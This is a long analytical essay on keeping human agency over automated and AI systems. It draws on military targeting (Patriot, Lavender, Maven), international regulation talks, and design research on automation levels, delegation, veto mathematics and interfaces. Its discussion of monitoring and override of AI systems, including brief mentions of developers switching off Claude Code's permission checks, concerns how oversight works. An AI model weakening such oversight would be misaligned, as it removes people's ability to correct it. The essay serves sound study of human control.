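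The Patriot system worked well against ballistic missiles, the threat it was built for. The Defense Science Board found that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles, with eight confirmed successes and one probable success. Bainbridge accepted that people cannot deal with failures that unfold within seconds. A missile attack can leave as little time, so an operator who must approve each launch may act too late to protect anyone.

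The value of requiring crew approval depends on how many of the objects on the screen are enemy missiles. Suppose that requiring approval prevents nine out of ten mistaken launches but lets one missile in ten through because the crew runs out of time. If the computer misclassifies two friendly aircraft in a day, approval would save 1.8 of them on average. It would also let through an average of ten missiles on a day with 100 enemy missiles, but only 0.1 on a day with one. Automatic fire is much easier to defend on a day with 100 missiles, but most days in 2003 were more like the day with one.

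A crew therefore has more influence if it can change the mode as conditions change. For example, it could let the system engage ballistic missiles automatically but require approval before firing at anything that might be an aircraft. This works only if the computer can tell the two apart, which it failed to do in 2003. Commanders can also reduce the risk by limiting automatic fire to certain areas and times, and by keeping their own aircraft out of those areas at those times.

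Cheap drones strengthen the case for automation, because a defender who needs a trained person for every shot may not keep up with an attacker who can send hundreds of drones. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. In September 2026, the Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply autonomous systems across the US armed forces.

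Time pressure is a weaker reason to automate attack than defence. A defender has to respond before an incoming missile hits, whereas an attacker can often wait, look again or call off the strike. Jamming gives attackers a different reason to automate, because it can cut a drone's radio link just when the pilot would have to approve the final dive. But a person could still have chosen the target before the link failed, which leaves more room for human judgement than letting the drone search for its own target.

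### Lavender and the twenty-second check

In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner, *Local Call*, published the journalist Yuval Abraham's investigation into Lavender, an Israeli targeting system. His six sources, all unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that Lavender used surveillance data to rate how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said that early in the war it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants.

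According to these officers, the army approved the use of Lavender's lists after finding that about 90% of a sample of several hundred were correct. From then on, it did not require officers to examine why the system had marked somebody. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly confirming that the person was a man. Some said that commanders had permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and that the army often bombed suspects at home because they were easier to find there.

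The Israeli army rejected the central claim, denying that it used any AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It said analysts must independently verify that each target complies with international law and the army's own rules.

Both accounts include a human decision before each attack but differ on how much that decision involved. If the officers are right, an officer could have worked through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been listed by mistake. Confirming that a target was male would have caught the women among them but none of the men. In signal detection terms, the check had a sensitivity of about zero for the most common mistake that mattered, marking a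 civilian man as a militant.

People outside the army cannot establish which account is accurate. Records of how many proposed targets analysts rejected, how long they took and what evidence they opened would help considerably. If commanders set the reported limits on civilian deaths, they exercised a great deal of agency, while the officer who confirmed names had very little. Giving the officer more time would not have changed those limits.

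### Targeting at greater speed

Armed forces have since used AI in targeting on a larger scale. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian report relaying *The Guardian*, states that Israel and the United States used AI targeting systems to carry out tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran. It adds that the Pentagon hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran.

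A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but officers may have had longer for each, because several teams can work in parallel and planners may have prepared many of the targets months earlier. The figure would be more worrying if the software had proposed most of the targets that day. Anews notes that public information does not always show how much people were involved in particular attacks.

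Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps aimed to make 1,000 good targeting decisions in an hour. In exercises, a cell of about 20 people using the Maven software matched the work of one that had needed some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, which may be enough to dismiss an empty field but is hardly enough to find out who lives in a house.

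### Experiments on advice, agency and responsibility

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how people use AI advice in a security task by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some participants received advice from a human analyst and others from an AI system, and the researchers varied how competent they said each was.

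People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. Whether participants changed their answers also depended on the difficulty of the task, their confidence in themselves and how competent the adviser was said to be. If knowledge of AI causes this pattern, a short introduction to AI could make soldiers rely on it more without making them better at judging it. But the researchers did not assign participants their level of knowledge, and those who know a lot about AI may differ in other ways. The participants were also members of the public answering a survey, without the pressure of combat, and Bode cites research suggesting that stress increases automation bias.

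In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, by Adriana Salatino and colleagues (2025), military cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack, based on the presence of enemies and the risk to civilians. Each cadet completed three blocks of trials: one without AI, one with an AI that leaned towards attacking, and one with an AI that leaned towards restraint. Each block mixed one type of morally difficult trial with two types that posed no moral conflict.

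The AI's advice influenced the cadets' decisions in the morally difficult trials, and they reported feeling less responsible when working with either AI. But an implicit measure of their sense of agency was higher in the morally difficult trials than in the others, which is another case of implicit and explicit measures diverging. The explicit result matters more for armed forces, because an aggressive system might push operators towards an attack and also make them feel less responsible for it. More cautious advice would not solve this, because the restrained AI also reduced the cadets' sense of responsibility. However, the cadets knew that nobody would die, and the experiment measured how responsible they felt rather than how much they had contributed.

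### Practices for preserving agency

Bode also led the project that produced The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit from the University of Southern Denmark. It draws on surveys, interviews and workshops with 49 people from technical, military, legal and political fields. In the toolkit, people have agency over a military AI system if they can:

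1. understand the system and reasonably foresee its effects in the situation at hand;
2. deliberate and decide what to do in time;
3. act in a way that affects how the system is used.

All three concern actual capacity rather than the feeling of control. They help identify what went wrong in particular cases. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could act, because they could hold fire, but they could not foresee that the computer would misclassify a returning aircraft as a missile. The officer who described 20-second checks could presumably reject a name, but had no time to deliberate.

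The toolkit lists 54 practices across the life of a system. Of these, 29 apply at or before the testing stage and only six apply when the system is in operation. The early stages have more practices because choices made then limit what an operator can do later.

Before development begins, political and military leaders define where a system may operate, for how long and against which kinds of target. They also decide which risks to accept, and match the amount of human intervention to the risk. For a high-risk use, they might require that people cross-check outputs and be able to override or switch off the system, and they might limit the overall speed of decisions. For the Patriot, one such boundary might have been a requirement that its classification criteria fit the missiles Iraq actually possessed.

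Developers then build the system so that an operator can tell when it is failing and can see the data that led it to identify a target. Procurement officials check that the supplier's priorities have not displaced the original objectives. Testers examine both whether the system works and whether users understand it, and they should be free to recommend against deploying it. Independent experts repeat the tests after certain updates, so that the armed forces don't depend on the supplier's claims.

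Training covers how to question outputs and recognise automation bias. According to the toolkit, this is especially important for senior commanders, who decide how others will use the system. In operations, staff use the system only in circumstances that the planners anticipated, log the targeting process and collect data much as a flight recorder does. Such logs could help settle a dispute like the one over Lavender. Afterwards, reviewers compare what happened with the original risk assessment and decide whether to keep, change or retire the system.

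This is a useful list of places where people can still change the outcome, but the practices are the contributors' recommendations, and nobody has shown that following them improves decisions. The toolkit advises designers to provide enough information without causing overload, but does not indicate how much is enough. A crew with only 15 seconds may be unable to observe a limit on the speed of decisions. The toolkit also assumes that people will use their agency in line with the humanitarian principles behind the laws of war. If commanders want more targets than their staff can examine, better displays and training will do little to stop them.

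Armed forces may not follow even their own guidelines. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits US government bodies for Congress. The office asked officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about six principles from a 2021 memo, one of which concerns monitoring. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The Pentagon office that helps teach staff about the guidelines had filled three of its ten positions. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten officials can't represent 300 projects, but the answers suggest that the Pentagon can easily promise monitoring while project staff leave it to somebody else.

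### What armed forces and states require

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires the weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, so a commander might meet the standard by deciding where and when to switch on a weapon whose behaviour she understands.

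The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before deployment. It exempts some of them, including supervised systems that defend crewed bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. This exemption closely matches the case for automated defence. The word "appropriate" sensibly lets the standard vary with the weapon, but it also leaves the directive without a minimum. By late September 2026, the Pentagon was revising the directive again but had not released a new version, according to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), the Indian news agency IANS's summary of a *Washington Post* report.

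The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants binding international rules on autonomous weapons. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), it wants states to ban those that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Since 2021, the ICRC has proposed limits on the types of target, the area and duration of use, and use near civilians, along with human supervision that allows timely intervention. Missile defence could continue within those limits. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, takes a similar view and would also ban any autonomous weapon that people cannot meaningfully control.

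China's definition is much narrower. In a 2022 working paper, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It listed several characteristics of these weapons, one of which is that nobody can stop them once they have started. If a weapon must have all of these characteristics to be unacceptable, adding an off switch would take it outside the ban, even if nobody had time to use the switch.

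States that oppose new rules often reply that the existing laws of war are enough. These laws already require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Supporters of a treaty can accept this and still argue that a commander who can't predict what a weapon will strike can't carry out these duties. The two sides then disagree partly about whether to write down what the law already implies, and partly about whether to add new rules, such as the ban on targeting people.

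### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The treaty already has protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

In September 2026, a group of government experts finished a report on possible elements of an agreement. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomed the report's statement that complying with international law requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and other states had insisted on removing references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. IANS adds that the United States and Russia forced the removal of a requirement for people to review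 targets selected by AI. The report still includes a general demand for human control, but it leaves out much of what an operator would need to exercise it. A person who can't predict or understand a system lacks the first element of agency in the Danish toolkit.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding agreement. On 21 November, the conference instead agreed to spend two more years "elaborating" an instrument (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). The expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding.

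*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened overnight. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three neither was in the text. Løvold favours a treaty and blames both countries. Diplomats quoted by Antena 3 accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but thought the US delegates had looked for a compromise.

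Many states support binding rules, but the count depends on the question. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations in September. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, reports that about 100 states at the conference supported binding rules within a fairly short time. In October, 163 states had backed a call to negotiate an instrument in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. Antena 3 also reports that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement, while China, Iran and Ukraine supported a new protocol or were open to one.

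The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and pointed out that a binding agreement was still possible. ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Both assessments are accurate, but the decision does not oblige any army to change what its operators can see, decide or stop. Supporters could seek a treaty outside the convention, as states did to ban cluster munitions in 2008. That would let them proceed without Russia's consent, but the treaty would not bind Russia.

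### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to permit any lawful use of their models. Anthropic, whose models the US military was already using, refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a public statement in February that current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons. He accepted that partly autonomous weapons were vital in Ukraine and that fully autonomous ones might one day be critical to national defence. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

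The Pentagon argued that a private supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. The objection is serious because voters can't remove a company's executives, and a supplier that can withdraw its software has influence over operations it isn't accountable for. The Danish toolkit also warns against letting suppliers' priorities displace political and military leaders' objectives, but it assumes that those leaders have set limits. Where the law allows a use and the military's own policy requires only "appropriate" judgement, a supplier's refusal may be the only firm limit. That refusal applies only to the supplier's own product, so the military can turn to a competitor with fewer conditions.

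## Dividing the work between person and machine

A rule that requires "appropriate" human judgement, like the Pentagon's, leaves designers to decide which tasks an operator should keep. Bainbridge argued that if designers automate everything a machine does better under normal conditions, operators will struggle when the machine stops. Researchers have since tried to measure how much worse those operators perform.

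### What extra automation costs

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two amounts of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of a function, or if it went on to later functions, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information. For each experiment they calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if a result always rises with automation and −1 if it always falls. These are the averages:

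| Result | Correlation with the amount of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down and the person takes over | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | −0.24 |

More automation helped people while it worked but hurt them when they had to take over. It also reduced their workload, but this effect was weak and varied a lot between experiments.

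People performed much worse after automation broke down if it had been selecting actions rather than only analysing information. Across six experiments that spanned both kinds of automation, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Only two of the six appear to have measured that performance, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing actions keeps people aware of what is going on. If so, a display that forecasts a patient's blood pressure is less risky than software that recommends a dose, even if the nurse has to approve every dose.

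The pooled results show no safe medium level of automation, although some earlier researchers had recommended one as the best compromise. Each increase in automation seems to bring both more benefit and more risk, so the right amount depends on how often the automation fails. Suppose automatic dosing prevents ten harmful errors a year on a ward, but each breakdown harms three patients instead of one because the nurses are out of practice. Automatic dosing is then worthwhile if it breaks down fewer than five times a year.

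Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students, so the results are more useful as a warning than as a forecast for a particular hospital.

### Can control and automation both be high?

A single scale of automation implies that the operator loses control as the machine does more. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejects that assumption. He puts human control on one axis and automation on the other, and argues that good designs can often have a lot of both. One of his examples is a pump that delivers pain relief, for instance after surgery:

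| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, and a timer blocks doses that come too close together | The patient squeezes a trigger, software chooses a suitable dose, and staff in a control centre monitor hundreds of pumps |
| **Low human control** | A drip delivers a fixed amount | Software chooses the doses from sensor readings and the time of day |

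For pain relief, Shneiderman prefers a design with high human control and high automation. Sensors can't measure how much pain a patient feels, so it makes sense to let her ask for relief. He assigns high automation and low human control to pacemakers, airbags and defensive weapons because they have to act before anyone could intervene.

Human control and automation can both be high in a patient-controlled pain pump, because the patient decides when she needs relief and the software decides how much is safe. Similarly, the user of a phone camera chooses the subject and the moment, while the software sets the focus and exposure.

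When a person and a machine disagree about a single decision, only one can prevail. A patient-controlled pain pump delivers a dose only if the patient asks for one and the software permits it. If she squeezes the trigger during the lockout period, typically 6 to 10 minutes, she gets nothing. This design works well because withholding a dose is the safer mistake. A patient on a vasopressor may die if the drug stops, so the designer of that pump has to decide whether the person or the machine prevails.

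Elevator designers settle in advance who has control by giving firefighters an override. Boeing did not do this clearly with the 737 MAX, whose MCAS software could push the aircraft's nose down because one sensor was faulty, even while the pilots were trying to raise it. The manual did not mention MCAS, and the pilots had no training in switching to manual override. Shneiderman fairly classes this as excessive automation, but the pilots were also in conflict with the software over a single decision and did not know it.

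So his framework is right about whole devices but much less helpful for individual decisions. He acknowledges that researchers still need objective measures of control and autonomy. Until they have them, a supplier can claim without proof that its product belongs in the best corner.

### Moving tasks during the work

In adaptive automation, the system moves tasks between itself and the operator as conditions change, so designers don't have to fix the division of work in advance. One early aim was to keep fighter pilots' workload at the best level. For example, an air-defence console might start classifying aircraft automatically when more than five appear on the screen, and return the job to the crew when there are fewer.

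With adaptive automation, the operator decides how to do her current tasks, but not when tasks shift between her and the machine. By 2007, engineers considered the benefits of adaptive automation over fixed automation well documented, although there was little research on people supervising uncrewed vehicles.

Adaptive automation fails if the operator doesn't notice that a task has moved. The officer whose order led to the Hornet shootdown did not realise what "ready" would do in automatic mode, even though people had chosen that mode. Adaptive automation could change the mode without anyone ordering it. The system can also misjudge what the operator needs. An operator who has not noticed an emergency looks idle, so a system that responds to workload may give her more to do. It may also hand back a task at a bad time, as when Claude Code returns approvals to a developer after its classifier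 has blocked several actions.

In adaptable automation, the operator shifts tasks between herself and the machine. Miller and Parasuraman argue in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* that this flexibility can improve her awareness, balance her workload and raise overall performance. She is less likely to be surprised by a change she ordered herself, and she can use information the system lacks. For instance, a Patriot crew that learned of friendly aircraft in the area could switch to manual mode.

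Deciding what to delegate takes work, and the operator has the least time for it when she most needs help. If handing over a task takes 20 seconds and then saves 2 seconds a minute, she saves no time overall for the first ten minutes. She may also choose whatever is convenient, like the developers who turned off Claude Code's permission prompts.

Some systems let either the operator or the machine change the level of autonomy during a task. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin describe such a controller for a robot in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, and they tested it in two experiments modelled on disaster response, one with a simulated robot and one with a real one. Such a design needs a rule for disagreements, because otherwise the operator could take control of the robot and lose it again a moment later.

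### Delegating by preset plans

Miller and Parasuraman propose to make delegation quicker with Playbook, a system modelled on the set moves that sports teams rehearse. A "play" is a short name for a goal and a limited range of ways to reach it. They built a prototype for planning uncrewed aircraft missions.

Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, works through a play called "overfly target", which sends an aircraft close enough to a target to photograph it. An operator in a hurry can call the play and let the software choose the aircraft and the route. If she has more time or knows of a danger on the way, she can direct the aircraft from one waypoint to the next. She also decides which resources the software may use and how much authority it has. Miller distinguishes seven levels of authority, from full to none, and points out that one mission can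 combine several:

| Part of the mission | Authority | What is left to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Get an aircraft into the air | Approval | She must approve the plan before the software carries it out |
| Fly to the target | Full | Nothing, and the software need not report back |
| Photograph the target | Recommend | She chooses the course of action and who carries it out |
| Finish the mission | Inform | She learns what the software did but can't override it |

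Setting the authority separately for each part lets the operator keep the decisions she cares about without having to fly the aircraft.

In early experiments with RoboFlag, a game in which one person supervises a team of robots, a flexible delegation interface improved performance. Plays have also helped operators in the situations designers wrote them for. Situations that no play fits are harder, because operators who normally call plays may be out of practice at giving detailed instructions.

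Delegation could also reduce unnecessary alarms. *Trust and Delegation* (Miller, 2014) gives the example of an anaesthetist who supervises several subordinates. She reviews their plans at the start and hears periodic updates, but they interrupt her only if they depart significantly from the plan. Software that has a record of what the operator asked for can use the same test to decide when to interrupt.

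The main weakness is that no instruction can mention everything. A football captain who calls for a long pass doesn't need to tell his team not to shoot their opponents, because they share the rules of their society. Software has only the background rules that programmers have given it, so an uncrewed aircraft might follow its orders perfectly and still run out of fuel on the way home. Miller wants the software to check each play against such limits and warn the operator before the play starts. This would catch the fuel problem but miss any limit that nobody thought to include.

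Miller concedes that an operator who can override the automation may still step in too late or make the system unstable by intervening.

### Sharing one control

With all of these methods, either the operator or the machine does a task at any moment, not both. Sheridan and Verplank called this trading control, and distinguished it from sharing control, in which both work on the same task at once. In haptic shared control, the operator and the machine act on a single physical control, such as a steering wheel or a joystick, and each responds to the force the other applies.

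Suppose a motor pulls a car's steering wheel towards the angle that the software has calculated. In the simplest design, the motor behaves like a spring:

turning force = stiffness × (software's angle − actual angle)

If the driver wants to turn 10 degrees further than the software does, and the stiffness is 0.3 newton metres per degree, she must hold the wheel against 3 newton metres. On an ordinary steering wheel, this feels like holding up about 1.6 kg at the rim. At 2 newton metres per degree, it feels like nearly 11 kg. The designer's choice of stiffness therefore determines how hard it is for the driver to resist the software, though she still decides from moment to moment how far to give way.

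This approach appeals for driving because a driver who is holding the wheel and can feel where the software is steering is already involved when they need to take over. In TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don’t become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023), David Abbink, a professor of haptic human-robot interaction, says that people often have no realistic chance to intervene before a semi-autonomous car crashes. One driver, Jeremy Banner, died 10 seconds after switching on his Tesla's autopilot, when a truck turned onto the road ahead.

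A driver who shares the steering with an automated system may not be paying attention. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the earlier literature on partly automated cars as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on. Similarly, a driver whose steering wheel applies a guiding force could let it do most of the steering and react slowly if the force disappeared.

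The students in Woolford and Suzuki's study felt little agency when a computer pulled their hands, but the computer chose buttons at random, unlike a guide that is usually right. For security-critical work, the more important test is how well people perform when the guidance is wrong or stops.

Haptic sharing also suits only decisions that can be adjusted by degree, as when a surgeon moves an instrument slightly less far than the software suggests. Disconnecting a server is all or nothing, so a security analyst can't share that decision with the software in the same way.

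### When the person makes the result worse

All of these methods assume that the operator's contribution is worth having. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested that assumption by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI system did alone, and the two did together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), published in October 2026, is a similar analysis of experiments with generative AI and covers 420 papers, almost all of them new.

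Both analyses use Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In the 2024 analysis, people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding the AI improved results by an effect size of 0.46 when people were better alone, but adding a person lowered results by 0.54 when the AI was better alone. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the combinations.

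The comparison is slightly unfair to the human-AI combinations because the researchers identified the better performer after seeing both scores, and the higher of two noisy scores is often partly luck. A hospital would have to choose in advance. Results also vary widely between experiments, and only 171 of the 1,955 results in the newer analysis include the AI working alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data for that analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the findings of the two analyses agree, even though the AI systems they cover are very different.

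The evidence is weak, but it favours giving people particular jobs over asking them to check everything, and it does not justify removing them altogether. In most of the decision tasks in the 2024 analysis, the person and the AI each worked out a complete answer, and the person then chose. Only three experiments gave them separate parts of the task in advance, and these showed a small gain that could easily have been due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, combinations that divided the labour did better than the others, although those experiments may have differed in other ways.

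### When a veto helps

The conditions for a useful veto follow from some simple algebra. Suppose a machine chooses between two actions and is right in a share *a* of cases. The operator corrects a share *h* of its wrong choices and mistakenly reverses a share *f* of its right ones. Together, they are right in this share of cases:

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

This is higher than *a* only if

h / f > a / (1 − a)

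The right-hand side is the odds that the machine is right. An operator who vetoes at random reverses right and wrong choices equally often, so her ratio is 1. She makes the results worse whenever the machine is right more than half the time. To help such a machine, she has to recognise its errors better than chance, and by a margin that grows quickly as it improves. The last column shows what this means for an operator who corrects 60% of the errors:

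| Machine is right | Ratio she must exceed | Right choices she can reverse before doing net harm |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 2.7 | 22% |
| 90% | 9 | 6.7% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.6% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 0.06% |

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI system detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people alone managed 55%, and the two together reached 69%, which was better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. If people corrected 40% of the AI's errors, they must also have reversed about 20% of its right answers. They would then have been twice as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. But the AI was right 2.7 times as often as it was wrong, so they needed to be at least 2.7 times as likely to avoid lowering its accuracy.

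On pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. To reach 90%, they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 pictures.

An operator can improve on the machine's accuracy in two ways. She may have information that the machine lacks. The patient knows how much pain she is in, and an air-defence headquarters may know that a friendly aircraft is flying home. Or she may have the same information but catch errors the machine makes by using it badly, as people probably did with the birds. If the machine already makes the best possible use of everything she knows, her veto can't improve its accuracy.

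Either advantage helps only if her veto comes in time. If she notices 60% of the errors but half of her vetoes come too late, *h* is only 30%.

Like the cut-off for flagging errors, the standard depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a wrong action is 50 times worse than a wrong veto, the required ratio falls by a factor of 50, to about 2 for a machine that is right 99% of the time. If a wrong action is 200 times worse, even random vetoes would help, so the machine should not be taking that action at all.

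A designer can also limit the veto to the cases where it helps. Suppose software reads 900 routine scans with 98% accuracy and 100 unusual ones with 70% accuracy. A radiologist corrects half of its errors on both kinds and wrongly reverses 5% of its right answers, so she is 10 times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one. She corrects more errors than she introduces only if this ratio exceeds 2.3 on the unusual scans and 49 on the routine ones. If she can override the software on every scan, she corrects 24 errors and introduces about 48. If she can override it only on the unusual scans, she corrects 15 and introduces about 4.

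The designer has to know in advance which scans are unusual, and an error on a scan that looks routine would go unchecked. The radiologist would also see only hard cases, which is how Bainbridge thought operators lost their skills. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled results from people working with an AI system that was running, whereas Onnasch and colleagues also looked at what happened after a breakdown. A hospital could reasonably accept slightly worse results for a while so that its radiologists could still read scans when the software failed, but it doesn't have to give them a harmful veto to do this, because they can practise on old scans with known diagnoses.

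## Interfaces that help operators understand, question and redirect a system

An operator's veto helps only if she can recognise a machine's errors and act before they do harm, and both depend on what the screen shows her. Suppose a ventilator alarm reads "reduce pressure, 92% confidence". The nurse can obey or refuse, but she can't tell from the message which is right.

In this hypothetical case, the patient will be in danger 90 seconds after the alarm. The nurse needs 15 seconds to reach the bed and 30 to carry out a treatment. That leaves her 45 seconds to understand the problem, question the advice and redirect the machine.

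### Seeing what the machine is doing and will do next

Coactive design, for which Johnson and colleagues set out a full method in 2014, treats a person and a machine as teammates who depend on each other. SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), a guide from a European aviation project, describes the steps. Designers break the work into tasks, list who could perform or support each one, and then specify three things:

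- **Observability:** what each teammate needs to see of the other's work.
- **Predictability:** what each needs to be able to anticipate.
- **Directability:** how each can change what the other does.

Capable machines with a lot of authority tend to be hard to understand. Johnson and colleagues argue that on complex problems this opacity can outweigh the benefits of more autonomy.

A designer could make the ventilator observable by displaying the size of each breath and the last setting the software changed. A line such as "In 20 seconds, breaths will drop from 450 ml to 350 ml unless you cancel" would make it predictable. The nurse can read that in about three seconds and know what will happen if she does nothing. The software also needs information about the nurse's actions. If she opens the breathing circuit to clear the tube, the pressure collapses, and the software might classify this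 as a leak unless she can press a button to report what she is doing.

SafeTeam cites a study by Le Goff and colleagues in which messages about a system's next action improved people's sense of control and their acceptance of the system. This doesn't show that they caught more errors. The method also requires a detailed task analysis, which many organisations can't afford. If managers respond to better technology by giving nurses more duties, the nurses may no longer have time to read a display that worked well when it was new. In *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025) consider the three properties crucial for transparency, but their review of twelve articles found gaps in how designers provide for oversight.

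### Showing the physical limits of the process

A nurse can know what a ventilator is about to do without knowing whether it will help the patient. Ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed around 1990, addresses this problem by displaying the physical laws and limits that govern the process. Because these laws hold during every fault, they can help operators detect faults that nobody foresaw and programmed an alarm for. For example, if more water flows into a tank than out of it and the level does not rise, an operator can tell that the tank is leaking or an instrument is wrong.

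For a ventilator, the relevant law is approximately

pressure at the machine = baseline pressure + (flow × resistance) + (volume ÷ compliance)

Resistance is how hard it is to push air through the tube and airways, and compliance is how easily the lungs stretch. The table applies the formula to a 450 ml breath. The figures are invented and given in centimetres of water.

| | Before the alarm | Partly blocked tube | Stiff lungs |
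|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline pressure | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Pushing air through the tube and airways | 10 | 26 | 10 |
| Stretching the lungs | 9 | 9 | 25 |
| **Total at the machine** | **24** | **40** | **40** |
| Pressure inside the lungs | 14 | 14 | 30 |

Both faults produce the same total, so an alarm based on the total can't distinguish them, even though they need different responses. If the lungs are stiff, cutting each breath to 350 ml protects them by lowering the pressure inside them from 30 to about 24. If the tube is partly blocked, the lungs aren't under strain, and smaller breaths would give the patient 22% less air for no benefit. The nurse should clear the tube instead.

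The ventilator can separate the pressure caused by resistance to flow from the pressure inside the lungs by briefly pausing the flow at the end of a breath, provided the patient isn't trying to breathe at that moment. With no flow, resistance adds no pressure, so only the pressure inside the lungs remains. The screen could then show the total as a stacked bar, and a trained nurse might need five seconds to see which part had grown.

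Ecological displays need working sensors and a process that engineers understand well. They are likely to be less useful to security analysts than to nurses, pilots and plant operators, because no equation determines whether a login is an attack, while a fairly simple one describes how air behaves in a tube.

### When a confidence score misleads

Hattab argues that "bad AI" fails like a bad user interface, by misrepresenting the state of the system so that people act on false information. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a flood of alarms overwhelmed the operators, and an indicator light led them to believe that a critical valve had closed, when it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after misreading an ambiguous display of its altitude and identity. Hattab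 does not think that human error alone explains either case.

A message of "92% confidence" could mislead a nurse in the same way. She may read it as the chance that lower pressure will help this patient, when it may only measure how closely her readings resemble past cases in which lower pressure helped. If few of those cases involved a blocked tube, the software could report high confidence and still be wrong. Hattab recommends messages that give the reason for the uncertainty, for example that the input is unlike anything in the model's training data. The operator, he points out, is also uncertain about what the model is doing and what her intervention will cause, and a percentage does not reduce that uncertainty.

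The comparison with the valve light describes the danger well but makes the solution look easier than it is. Engineers could have corrected the light by measuring the valve's position, but no sensor can measure whether a model is right about a new patient.

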